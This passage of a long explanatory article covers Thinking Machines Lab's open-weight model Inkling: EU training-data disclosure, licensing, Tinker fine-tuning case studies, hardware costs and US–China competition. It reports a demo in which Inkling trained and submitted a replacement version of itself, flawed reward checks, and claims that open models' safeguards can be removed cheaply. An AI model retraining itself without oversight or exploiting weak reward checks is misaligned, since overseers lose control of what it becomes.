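The EU summary also doesn't name the outside models that wrote some of Inkling's training examples. Under synthetic data, Thinking Machines Lab mentions only "internal models and third party models", though it named Kimi K2.5 in its launch post the same day.

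Under the European Commission's template, a developer that trains directly on another model's output should name each model that is on the market and link to that model's own summary, if there is one. It should describe any other models it used this way. The Commission says this is partly to help companies understand how others have used their models.

The lab put "N/A" under "model dependencies", which covers only models made by modifying an existing one. The lab trained Inkling from scratch, so Kimi's name belongs under synthetic data instead.

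### The C+ and how other developers did

Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) of the AI Accountability Lab pointed out that the Commission gave the public no way to judge whether a summary is transparent and useful enough. The lab therefore devised its own test. Its *Methodology* breaks the template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gives a specific contact address, and weights each from 1 to 25 by importance. The transparency score is based on clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score is based on accessibility and comprehension, and reflects whether someone such as a copyright holder could act on the information.

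The group scored Thinking Machines Lab's summary for Inkling at 67 percent for transparency and 71 percent for usefulness. Both scores fall in the C+ range (60 to 75 percent), which means "adequate", with major limitations.

| Part of the summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Document as a whole | 87% | 81% |
| General information | 72% | 100% |
| Public datasets | 54% | 100% |
| Private datasets | 89% | 100% |
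| Crawled data | 57% | 40% |
| User data | 100% | – |
| Synthetic and other data | 64% | 59% |
| Data processing | 100% | 79% |

The lab scored lowest on transparency about public datasets and on the usefulness of its information about crawling. Some of its high scores were easy to earn. It got full marks on user data by answering "no" twice, and it did well on private datasets partly because the Commission asks for little information about them.

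The group generally assumes a developer's answers are true unless the summary contradicts itself. A high grade therefore means the developer filled in the template well, but it is not evidence that the developer collected the data lawfully. The researchers also acknowledge that the grading weights are their own judgments.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 64 graded summaries, apparently from best to worst, and Inkling's is 16th. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.)

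| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Thinking Machines Lab, Inkling | C+ | C+ |
| MiniMax, M3 | C+ | C |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
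| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Small European projects received most of the top grades, which shows that a developer can answer the questions fully, though a commercial lab may have more secrets to protect. Nvidia's Nemotron did better than Inkling on transparency.

The group found no summary for another 46 models that it thinks need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It also lists none for Kimi K2.5, so even if Thinking Machines Lab had named that model, it may have had no summary to link to.

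### Inkling and the EU's threshold for systemic risk

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law currently presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in this class, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Inkling's pretraining is estimated to have taken slightly more, about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

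Crossing the threshold can also remove an open model's exemptions. The European Commission (2025) explains that developers of free and open-source models normally don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because releasing a model's weights may reveal little about its data. If the model has systemic risk, they lose all three exemptions. They must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and misuse.

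According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can contest the presumption by arguing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Thinking Machines Lab could cite test results, since Inkling trails the best closed models on most tests. If the Commission accepts this argument, the extra duties end when it informs the developer.

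Neither the lab nor the Commission appears to have stated publicly how the law classifies Inkling, or whether the lab sent a notification. Thinking Machines didn't mention the question in its July account of why it released the weights. The European Commission's *Article 52* provides for a public list of models with systemic risk, but no such list seems to have appeared. The lab named an EU representative in its summary, but this doesn't settle Inkling's status, because an exempt developer may appoint one without having to. The lack of a public statement also doesn't show whether the lab has complied with the law.

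Companies that fine-tune Inkling are unlikely to take on a developer's duties. The Commission generally treats them as developers of a new model only if they use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Inkling, that would mean training on about 15 trillion more tokens.

### Apache 2.0 and the acceptable-use policy

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the model for any purpose, without paying. People who pass it on must include the license, keep existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed. Anyone who fine-tunes the model can keep their version private or sell it under different terms. The copyright permission is irrevocable.

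Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets much narrower terms. The lab claims that anyone who downloads or uses the weights, or a modified version, agrees to the policy. Forbidden uses include weapons of mass destruction and child abuse material, but also unlicensed professional advice, most sexually explicit content, and automated decisions that affect a person's rights in areas such as finance, employment and insurance. The lab can change the policy at any time and treats continued use as acceptance.

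Suppose a bank fine-tunes Inkling to reject loan applications without human involvement. Apache 2.0 allows this, and the policy forbids it.

A Hugging Face user argued that the lab should either state the additional terms, for example in a NOTICE file, or stop using the Apache label. A NOTICE file would warn people about the terms, but it wouldn't resolve the conflict, because under Apache 2.0 such a file is only informational and can't change the license.

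Another user, xlr8harder, runs an independent mirror of Thinking Machines Lab's files on the same site and offers the weights under Apache 2.0 with no further restrictions. xlr8harder states that the policy is not part of the license or a condition of downloading from the mirror. The lab's repository had no separate license file when xlr8harder copied the files, so xlr8harder added one.

The lab would probably find it harder to enforce the policy against someone who downloaded the mirror than against a Tinker customer, who has accepted the lab's terms of service and whose access it can cut off. But the mirror's statement is only its operator's interpretation, and the operator notes that it doesn't affect any separate agreement a user may have with the lab.

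People who use Inkling through another company may face other terms. NVIDIA's *thinkingmachines inkling* (2026) states that the company's Open Model Agreement governs use of the model on its service. It cites Apache 2.0 as additional information and lists the lab's policy among its references.

Inkling's exemptions in the EU could also depend on whether the policy counts as part of the license. Apache 2.0 alone meets the European Commission's conditions for a free license, and the lab's paid Tinker service doesn't count against Inkling because people can also get the weights for free. The Commission accepts safety restrictions in a free license if they are proportionate to a significant risk, so if the policy counts as part of the license, the lab might have to justify each of the policy's bans, including the one on automated insurance decisions.

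## Fine-tuning and running Inkling in practice

Anyone may use Inkling without paying Thinking Machines Lab, so the lab earns money by selling computing time on Tinker, its service for training and running models. Tinker customers have reported large gains from fine-tuning, but the best-documented cases started from other companies' models. Inkling is expensive to run, and by November 2026 the lab's own smaller models had become strong alternatives.

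### Free weights and a paid service

Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists separate charges for reading a prompt, generating an answer and training. Inkling costs $1.00 per million input tokens and $4.05 per million output tokens. Input that the service has recently processed costs $0.17 per million tokens, which saves money for agents because they resend much of the same text at every step.

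The lab can't charge much more than this for answers, because any company with enough chips may download Inkling and sell access to it. According to LLM Reference, a directory of AI models, Baseten charged $1.00 and $4.05 when Tinker still charged $1.87 and $4.68. The lab now charges the same as Baseten. Training is probably the better business, because it takes more specialized software and customers who have built their training around Tinker have a reason to stay.

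### What happens in a Tinker job

Suppose a law firm wants Inkling to label contract clauses as "standard" or "unusual". The firm collects clauses that its lawyers have already labeled, and a programmer writes a training script. The script can run on an ordinary computer because the heavy calculations happen on the lab's machines. As *Fine-Tuning Simplified* explains, customers control the training algorithm, while Tinker handles scheduling and recovers the job if a chip fails. A simple job has four steps:

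1. The script selects Inkling as the base model and sends a batch of labeled clauses.
2. Tinker compares the model's predictions with the lawyers' labels. Only the tokens of the answer count toward the error, as ypyl (2026), in *Tinker*, notes, so the model learns to write the label and not the clause.
3. Tinker works out how to change the trainable numbers to reduce the error, and updates them.
4. After many batches, the script saves a checkpoint and asks it to label new clauses, to see whether training is working.

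For reinforcement learning, the script uses the latest checkpoint to generate attempts, scores them with the customer's program, trains on the results and repeats. Agent-lightning, a project for training AI agents, describes this as a loop between a "sampling client" and a "training client".

Tinker leaves Inkling's own weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. This method is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights are arranged in matrices, which are tables of numbers. For a matrix W, LoRA adds two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses

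W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

where r, the rank, is the width of the thin matrices, and α is a scaling factor. Multiplying a column of three numbers by a row of three gives a table of nine, so six trained numbers can change nine weights. The price is flexibility. With the column (1, 2, 3) and the row (4, 5, 6), the rows of the table are (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18), all multiples of the same row. A higher rank adds more such patterns together.

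One matrix in an Inkling expert has 6,144 × 3,072 = 18,874,368 weights. At rank 32, B has 6,144 × 32 = 196,608 numbers and A has 32 × 3,072 = 98,304. Training therefore changes 294,912 numbers, about 1.6 percent as many as the original matrix contains. Rank 32 is a realistic choice. *Inkling Gutenberg DPO LoRA* was trained at that rank on Tinker to make Inkling prefer prose from old public-domain books to machine-written prose, using 3,719 pairs of passages and 116 training steps.

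LoRA saves memory during training because the program stores corrections and optimizer records only for the numbers it trains. It also lets several teams share one copy of the base model (SiliconANGLE, *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service*, 2025), which greatly lowers the lab's costs when the model fills 2 terabytes. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that LoRA often gives lower quality than training all the weights, but that the lab says its version can give similar quality. A small adapter is better suited to teaching a skill or style than to absorbing a large amount of new material.

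### How Inkling fine-tuned itself

In its launch demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab had Inkling do the programmer's part of such a job and train itself to avoid the letter "e". Inkling wrote a scoring function that gave an answer 10 points if it avoided the letter and 0 otherwise. It also wrote a prompt for generating practice answers, which asked for long, natural, grammatical text without the letter. Inkling produced these answers itself, since its settings turned off the option to use another model as a teacher. The settings also included a threshold of 10, so the program presumably discarded every answer that contained an "e".

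Inkling then trained on the examples for 96 steps, going through 32 batches three times. According to the log, the job ran Tinker's routine for supervised training, so the score seems to have been used to select examples and not as a reward for reinforcement learning. The whole process took about 27 minutes, after which Inkling submitted the new version as its own replacement.

This works even if a model follows the rule only some of the time. If it breaks the rule on one word in 100, a 100-word answer has a 37 percent chance of being perfect (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Discarding the failures leaves only perfect examples, and training on them makes the model follow the rule more reliably.

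The demonstration shows that Inkling can write a working training job, run it and check the result on a simple task, but it provides little evidence of how well Inkling learns harder tasks. The scoring function would give full marks to an empty answer, so the quality of the writing depended entirely on the prompt. The lab said the model had improved, but it gave no success rates from before and after training and reported no test of whether the model had become worse at anything else.

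### Bridgewater's models

The hedge fund Bridgewater has published the most detailed results from Tinker. In June 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* described a model that sorts financial documents, for example by whether a news story matters to an investor. Bridgewater chose Alibaba's Qwen3-235B as the base model because academic researchers had widely studied how it responds to fine-tuning.

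The untrained Qwen model averaged 44.8 percent accuracy on six tasks. Standard reinforcement learning raised this to 73.5 percent, still below the best closed model's 78.2 percent. Bridgewater then changed how it mixed the tasks, adjusted the training algorithm and used the model's best checkpoint as a teacher, which brought accuracy to 84.7 percent. The trained model made 30 percent fewer mistakes than the closed one and cost 13.8 times less per task.

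Bridgewater gave the closed models instructions written by its experts and also tried automatic prompt optimization, so they were not weak baselines. It also repeated the training with parts of the recipe removed. When it mixed all the tasks within each batch instead of alternating between them, accuracy fell to 72.2 percent. These controlled comparisons suggest that a customer who uses Tinker with a standard recipe might get no better results than a closed model with a good prompt would give.

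The comparison with closed models is harder for outsiders to check. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* noted that the numbers came from an internal evaluation, and PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street’s Own Data Just Beat GPT* pointed out that both companies have a commercial interest in them. PYMNTS also explained that the result is plausible because the right answers depended on Bridgewater's private way of working, which no general model could have learned from public text.

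Bridgewater's second project is easier to check because its code and data are public. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Kimi K2.6 on Tinker to turn ordinary questions into database queries. The trained model scored 91.4 percent with one answer per question and 93.0 percent when it chose among 16, level with the human benchmark. It also beat two leading closed models at 12 to 15 percent of their cost.

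Much of the work went into the training signal. In a sample of the usual training data, more than half of the queries labeled correct were wrong. Training Qwen3-235B on corrected data instead of the original raised its scores by 12 to 16 percent on three tests. The usual automatic check was also unreliable, because a wrong query can return the right result by chance. For example, a query that averages the prices of items instead of whole orders looks correct if every order in the database has one item. In a trial run, about a third of the rewards went to queries that weren't fully equivalent to the correct one.

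Both projects support the lab's case for fine-tuning, as does the forecasting model that Mantic built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but none of them is evidence that Inkling is a good model to fine-tune.

### Cognition's SWE-2 Flash

The most prominent product built on the Inkling family is SWE-2 Flash, a coding model from Cognition. *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (Cognition, November 4, 2026) confirms that the model started from Inkling-Small. All scores below are percentages reported by Cognition.

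| Test | Inkling-Small | SWE-2 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 3.2 | 24.0 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 27.7 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 17.4 | 60.1 | 77.0 | 66.6 | 59.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.9 | 20.0 | 42.3 | 16.4 | 39.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 64.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 82.0 | 94.4 |
| ExploitBench (attacking software) | 11.3 | 34.8 | 31.1 | 44.7 | 38.0 |

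Cognition's model is far better than Inkling-Small, but most customers could not afford this kind of fine-tuning. Cognition first trained the model on a few trillion tokens of articles, code and other text, then put it through large-scale reinforcement learning. The result is competitive with cheap closed models but not clearly better. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored higher on four of the five tests.

Cognition doesn't mention Tinker in its account, and Apache 2.0 doesn't require Cognition to pay the lab. The lab may have gained publicity from SWE-2 Flash but no income.

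Cognition trained Inkling-Small on cybersecurity to help defenders, and its score tripled, as the last row of the table shows. Attackers could use the same skills, so Cognition has not released the new weights publicly. Thinking Machines Lab's safety tests may not have covered a version of the model with this extra training.

### A published fine-tune of Inkling itself

Bespoke Labs, which builds training tasks for AI agents, trained the full Inkling model to repair one software project, the fontTools library. *Personalizing Inkling for your Code Repository with Post-Training*, published on September 2, describes how the company first trained the model on 146 successful repairs by Claude Opus 4.8, then used reinforcement learning on 92 new tasks. The evaluation included ten fontTools tasks that the model had not trained on and ten from SQLGlot, a project not used in training. The model attempted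 each of these tasks ten times.

| Test | Inkling | After copying Claude's repairs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| fontTools | 0% | 52% | 57% |
| SQLGlot | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 35.7% | 36.8% | 38.4% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 53.6% | 53.1% | 56.7% |

Bespoke Labs tested all three versions in the same way, so the table is a controlled comparison of the training's effects. The trained model kept its general coding ability and used 45 percent fewer tokens on Terminal-Bench. The effect of the reinforcement learning is uncertain, since a difference of five points over 100 attempts could easily be due to chance.

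The rise from zero is real, but it may reflect a new habit of running the project's full set of tests more than any knowledge of fontTools. Each task contained one bug that the instructions described and another that the model had to find, and running all the tests would be an obvious way to find the second. The original Inkling did this only four times in 100 attempts at the fontTools tasks, while the trained versions did it about two and a half times per attempt. This habit would explain why the model improved almost as much on SQLGlot. Bespoke Labs itself said the model might have learned to fix the particular kind of defect in its tasks.

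If so, telling the model to run all the tests before finishing might have achieved much of the gain at no cost. The published results cover only an ordinary request to fix the bug. They also leave out Claude's success rate on the held-out tasks, so a buyer can't tell whether training Inkling is better than paying for Claude.

### The memory and hardware it takes

The compressed version of Inkling stores each parameter in half a byte instead of two. At that size, its 975 billion parameters would take up about 490 gigabytes, but it needs 600 because the format also stores scaling numbers and the model needs working memory. Thinking Machines Lab lists two ways to run each version of Inkling, and Hugging Face gives the figures for Inkling-Small.

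| Version | Memory | Nvidia B300 chips | Older Nvidia H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling, 16-bit | 2 TB | 8 | 16 |
| Inkling, 4-bit | 600 GB | 4 | 8 |
| Inkling-Small, 16-bit | 600 GB | 4 | 8 |
| Inkling-Small, 4-bit | 180 GB | 1 | 2 |

Renting such hardware makes sense only with steady traffic. Hugging Face offers Inkling-Small on eight smaller Nvidia chips for $22 an hour, and it generates 140 tokens per second for a single user. One user running it continuously would get 504,000 tokens in an hour, at about $44 per million. Hosting companies charge less than a tenth of that even for the larger Inkling, because they spread the cost over many users.

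The software company Unsloth has compressed Inkling further, to about one bit for many of its weights. Hugging Face says this version is about 270 gigabytes, 86 percent smaller than the original, and keeps about 74 percent of the original's top-1 accuracy. That figure appears to measure how often the two versions choose the same next token. The loss is serious for long tasks because errors build up.

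Berenbaum, Parij and Venkatachalam (2026, *Cascadia*) ran Inkling without data-center chips. They used ordinary network cable to connect eleven PCs, each with an Intel processor and 64 gigabytes of memory, and put six of the model's 66 layers on each PC. They compressed the experts' weights to four bits.

| Simultaneous conversations | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each | Typical wait for the first token |
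|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 2 seconds |
| 15 | 24.6 | 1.6 | 6 seconds |
| 88 | 60.3 | 0.7 | 35 seconds |

A token has to pass through all eleven PCs in order, so most of them are idle when only one person uses the system. With more users, the PCs can work on different conversations at the same time, which raises the total speed but slows each conversation.

Eight tokens per second is faster than most people read, but Inkling generates a lot of text before it answers. At that speed, the 25,000 tokens it averaged per task on the July Intelligence Index would take at least 52 minutes. With a 64,000-token prompt, the first word of the answer took almost two hours to arrive, and a 128,000-token prompt produced nothing within six hours. The experiment shows that an organization could keep its data entirely on ordinary office machines if it used short prompts and could wait for answers,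 but most users would be better served by a smaller model.

### Hosts and users

In August 2026, CloudPrice, a price-comparison site, listed Inkling as available through Hugging Face, OpenRouter and Vercel for $0.95 to $1.00 per million input tokens and $4.05 per million output tokens, with a half-price option for work that can wait. Cloudflare's *Inkling 256K* still gives the lab's higher launch price for long contexts and describes the service as meant for low-traffic testing and internal use.

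Doubleword, another hosting company, stopped hosting Inkling on October 30, 2026. It recommended Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as the replacement and gave no reason for the change. Quality is an unlikely reason, since Nemotron scored three points lower than Inkling on the July index. Low demand is more likely, because a host has to reserve at least 600 gigabytes of chip memory for Inkling whether or not anyone is using it. Doubleword's customers could move to another host and keep the same model, which they couldn't do if the maker of a closed model withdrew it.

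Reports from individual users are mostly first impressions. In *What Thinking Machines’ Inkling Is Really Like, Part I*, semaphore found that Inkling's answers start with the conclusion, are divided into labeled sections and are unusually specific about the limits of its knowledge, but that its jokes are weak. semaphore called the model "shapeable", but had not yet fine-tuned it and wrote the review partly with Inkling's help.

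Thinking Machines Lab has indirectly acknowledged some of Inkling's weaknesses. In November, it wrote that Inkling 2 Small is easier to use than the original because it follows instructions better and "verifies its work without being asked". That fits Bespoke Labs' finding that the original rarely ran all the tests.

### Inkling against smaller and stronger models

Fine-tuning an open-weight model makes most sense when the right answers are private and the volume of work is high. Suppose a closed model costs 10 cents per document, and training a replacement costs $100,000, mostly for experts' time. With Bridgewater's 13.8-fold saving, running the replacement would cost 0.7 cents per document, and it would pay for itself after about 1.1 million documents. A company with 10,000 documents would be better off with the closed model, unless it can't send them to an outside service or needs the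 extra accuracy.

Waiting for better closed models may not help with tasks that depend on private knowledge. Bridgewater found GPT-5.4 only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2 on its tasks, at a 43 percent higher cost. But general models improve quickly at coding, so any advantage a customer gains there from fine-tuning may not last.

These arguments apply to any model on Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab wrote that its training runs suggest Inkling learns quickly from fine-tuning, but nobody has published a test that fine-tunes Inkling and competing models with the same data and recipe. Customers' choices are the next best evidence, and they don't favor the larger Inkling model. Cognition used Inkling-Small for its cheap model and, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for its strongest one.

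A new Tinker customer would usually do better to start with Inkling-Small, which matches Inkling on most tests at a fraction of the cost, or with Inkling 2 Small, which is far stronger. However, Inkling is better than Inkling-Small at recalling facts without a search tool, and it accepts audio, which Inkling 2 Small doesn't. Hugging Face also suggests using Inkling's answers to train a model small enough to run on a personal device.

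Customers who have fine-tuned Inkling can't transfer their adapter to a newer model, because the adapter consists of changes to Inkling's weights. They can reuse their examples and scoring programs, which are usually the expensive part.

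## Reception, and the contest with Chinese open-weight models

Early reviewers called Inkling a solid model but not a leading one. Some journalists and investors presented it as an American answer to China, whose developers made most of the strongest open-weight models in July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab didn't make that claim in its announcement. The description fits Inkling's origin and license better than its performance, and by December Amazon had released a stronger American model.

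### First reactions

Brodsky reported in *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI* that Chris Hay, an IBM engineer, had tried Inkling and found it "pretty good", with interesting architectural choices that set it apart from other models. Hay's colleague Aaron Baughman said the future of AI might depend less on the biggest model than on letting people customize and control their own. IBM staff have reason to like that idea because the company has its own family of open-weight models, Granite. Neither man cited test results.

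Willison thought Inkling looked competitive with Chinese open-weight models, and counted it as a viable American contender alongside Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma 4. He asked it to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. When he showed it the picture, Inkling described the bird as looking like "a stork or seagull". Latent Space, an AI newsletter, said the model was not state of the art but was a very solid baseline for American open models.

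The criticisms concerned documentation and competition. Willison complained that the model card was thin, and Raschka complained that ablations were missing. A full technical report, like the one DeepSeek published for V3, could have addressed both complaints.

In *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, 董 summarized a Financial Times report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The article noted that Inkling trailed some of the leading Chinese models, that OpenAI also offers open-weight models for customers to adapt, and that Amazon and Microsoft sell fine-tuning on customers' own data. Since the stronger Chinese models are also free to download, customers need some other reason to choose Inkling, possibly that it is American.

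### Who called Inkling an American answer

Thinking Machines Lab didn't mention China or competition between countries in its launch post. It compared Inkling with Chinese and American models in the same table, and credited DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.5 for what it had taken from them.

Others framed the release in national terms. The Taiwanese outlet TechNews presented it as a check on the expansion of Chinese models in its headline, *Thinking Machines 首款開放權重模型發表，制衡中國模型擴張* (2026). In *What does a bare-bones pickup truck have in common*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz called models like Inkling "the pickup truck of American AI", meaning that they are general-purpose, rugged and easy to customize. Wallstreetcn took nearly the opposite angle, with a headline about a former OpenAI executive whose first model drew on DeepSeek's design and Kimi's data.

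The phrase "American answer" also appears in a wider policy debate. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese labs the global default for open-weight AI and argues for a legal "safe harbor" for open weights. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the government must make safer open-weight models a national priority or it will cede the field to China.

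These writers want American models that companies would choose over Chinese ones. That is a higher standard than being the best American open-weight model, which Inkling was in July.

### How Chinese developers took the lead

In October 2026, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presented a timeline of key open-weight models to a Harvard class. The table sorts the models in his *Open Language Models* (2026) by their developers' home country.

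| Year | American | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LLaMA, Llama 2 | – | Mistral 7B, Mixtral |
| 2024 | Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek V2, DeepSeek V3 | – |
| 2025 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1, Qwen3, MiniMax-M1, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 | – |
| 2026 | – | GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | – |

One person's list of models includes two from Meta and two from DeepSeek for 2024, which put the United States and China level. For 2025, it includes five Chinese models and one American model. Inkling isn't on the list.

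Test scores show the same shift. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the best open-weight model in the spring of 2025 was an update of DeepSeek V3, which scored 22 on the Intelligence Index, 13 points behind the best closed model. By April 30, 2026, two Chinese models had scored 54, six points behind the best closed model, and the top ten open-weight models all came from Chinese labs. The best open-weight models from elsewhere were Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Super.

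In a passage that Willison quoted in November 2025, Lambert wrote that several Chinese labs began training their own foundation models only after DeepSeek, and that many Chinese companies took just six months to get close to the best open models.

American companies had more money and chips, but most of their strongest researchers were working on closed models. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that a few billion dollars would not be enough to beat Kimi or DeepSeek, because the most talented people work mainly at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In remarks that Lambert reproduced in *Interconnects* (2026), Patel praised Thinking Machines' team but said it was not as good as Moonshot AI's. He thought Moonshot's team was probably as skilled as those at the leading American labs and mainly lacked computing power.

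Another explanation, from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops*, is that cheap open models spread through China's factories and logistics networks, and data from their use helps improve the next models. This loop depends on users sharing their data, though, and an American company that runs a downloaded model privately sends none back to the developer.

American customers chose Chinese models mostly for their price. Artificial Analysis found in April that the top three open-weight models were comparable in intelligence to the leading closed models, at between a sixth and a half of the cost. The models were also easy to adapt and had permissive licenses.

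The Wallstreetcn article reported that by 2026 Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* reported that Chinese models dominated usage rankings there and on Hugging Face. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, which makes the Chinese share look larger, but they also leave out companies that run downloaded copies on their own servers. The figures are better evidence of what price-conscious developers choose than of the whole market.

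### The House chairs' report

Two House committees have since published some figures on private use. On November 20, 2026, their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, released the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

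IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the most detailed figures:

- Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

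Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures would miss this use completely.

The chairs compared the trend to the spread of cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairs argued that AI models will be harder to remove, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

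The comparison is only partly convincing. Chinese developers can't switch off or alter a copy that Airbnb has already downloaded, and the committees accepted that running models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A model could still have hidden flaws, and the chairs warned that ordinary tests may miss them.

Companies may also come to depend on new versions of a model. The chairs pointed out that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that had built its products around Qwen and couldn't get newer versions would keep the old model but could fall behind competitors.

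The chairs' other main concern was hacking. They cited an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They also said that users could remove such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. But this danger comes from the model's abilities and open weights, so an equally capable American open-weight model would be just as useful to attackers.

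It is also unclear how much damage such models have done so far. Lambert argued in the fall that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October, he largely stood by this view but said he was nervous about it.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations from the chairs. They want an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security to get lower initial costs.

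Chinese state media had already rejected the inquiry in August, when the committees wrote to DoorDash. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who called it politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the point about costs follows from the chairs' own findings that companies choose these models partly for their price, and that no American open-weight model matched them on the price and performance the market demands.

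They wrote this four months after Inkling came out, so they evidently didn't consider Inkling a sufficient answer. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes the dilemma they wanted companies to avoid as a choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Inkling is an American open-weight model, but in July it cost more per token than GLM-5.2 and was considerably weaker.

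### How well the description fits Inkling

Inkling's license is a strong advantage. Florian Brand, Lambert's podcast co-host, said in December that many developers were moving from fully open licenses to licenses with revenue-based conditions. Lambert named Nvidia and Thinking Machines as American companies that still use truly open licenses. Inkling's Apache 2.0 license therefore protects a growing company from later license fees, although the lab's separate acceptable-use policy makes the licensing position less clear.

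Inkling was also the highest-scoring American open-weight model in July. In Ozerov's test, its answers about China were less favorable to Beijing than those of any Chinese model. This difference would matter much more to a newspaper or a government office than to a company using the model to sort invoices.

The first argument against the description is that several Chinese open-weight models already performed better than Inkling in July. A company free to use any model had little reason to switch from GLM-5.2 to Inkling unless it needed audio or had concerns about Chinese models.

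The other objection is that Inkling relies on Chinese work, including DeepSeek-V3's expert design and Kimi K2.5's examples. One reply is that researchers publish methods so that others can use them. DeepSeek built on the transformer, which Google researchers developed, and Thinking Machines Lab cited papers by several other groups for the rest of Inkling's design. Using a published design doesn't give DeepSeek any control over Inkling or its users.

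The training examples are a more serious form of dependence, because they can pass on a model's habits as well as its skills. The chairs' proposed bill of materials would show Inkling as American if it listed only the models in a product, but it would have to include Kimi K2.5 if it also covered training data. A strict rule on origins might then exclude Inkling, the strongest American open-weight model of July 2026.

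The lab could avoid this problem by producing its own starting examples for later models. It didn't promise to do so in its launch post, saying only that future models will use more computing power in pretraining, post-training and reinforcement learning. The lab now has strong models that could write such examples, and it has already used Inkling as a teacher for Inkling-Small. But if Inkling wrote the examples for its successors, they could indirectly inherit some of Kimi's influence.

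*Thinky's Twinky Inkling*, in the newsletter mtslive, considered what would happen if all Chinese open models disappeared. It argued that fine-tuned American models could still beat closed ones on some tasks, which would make Inkling useful insurance even for companies that now prefer Qwen or Kimi. But its main example, Bridgewater's financial model, started from Qwen, not Inkling.

### Other American open-weight models

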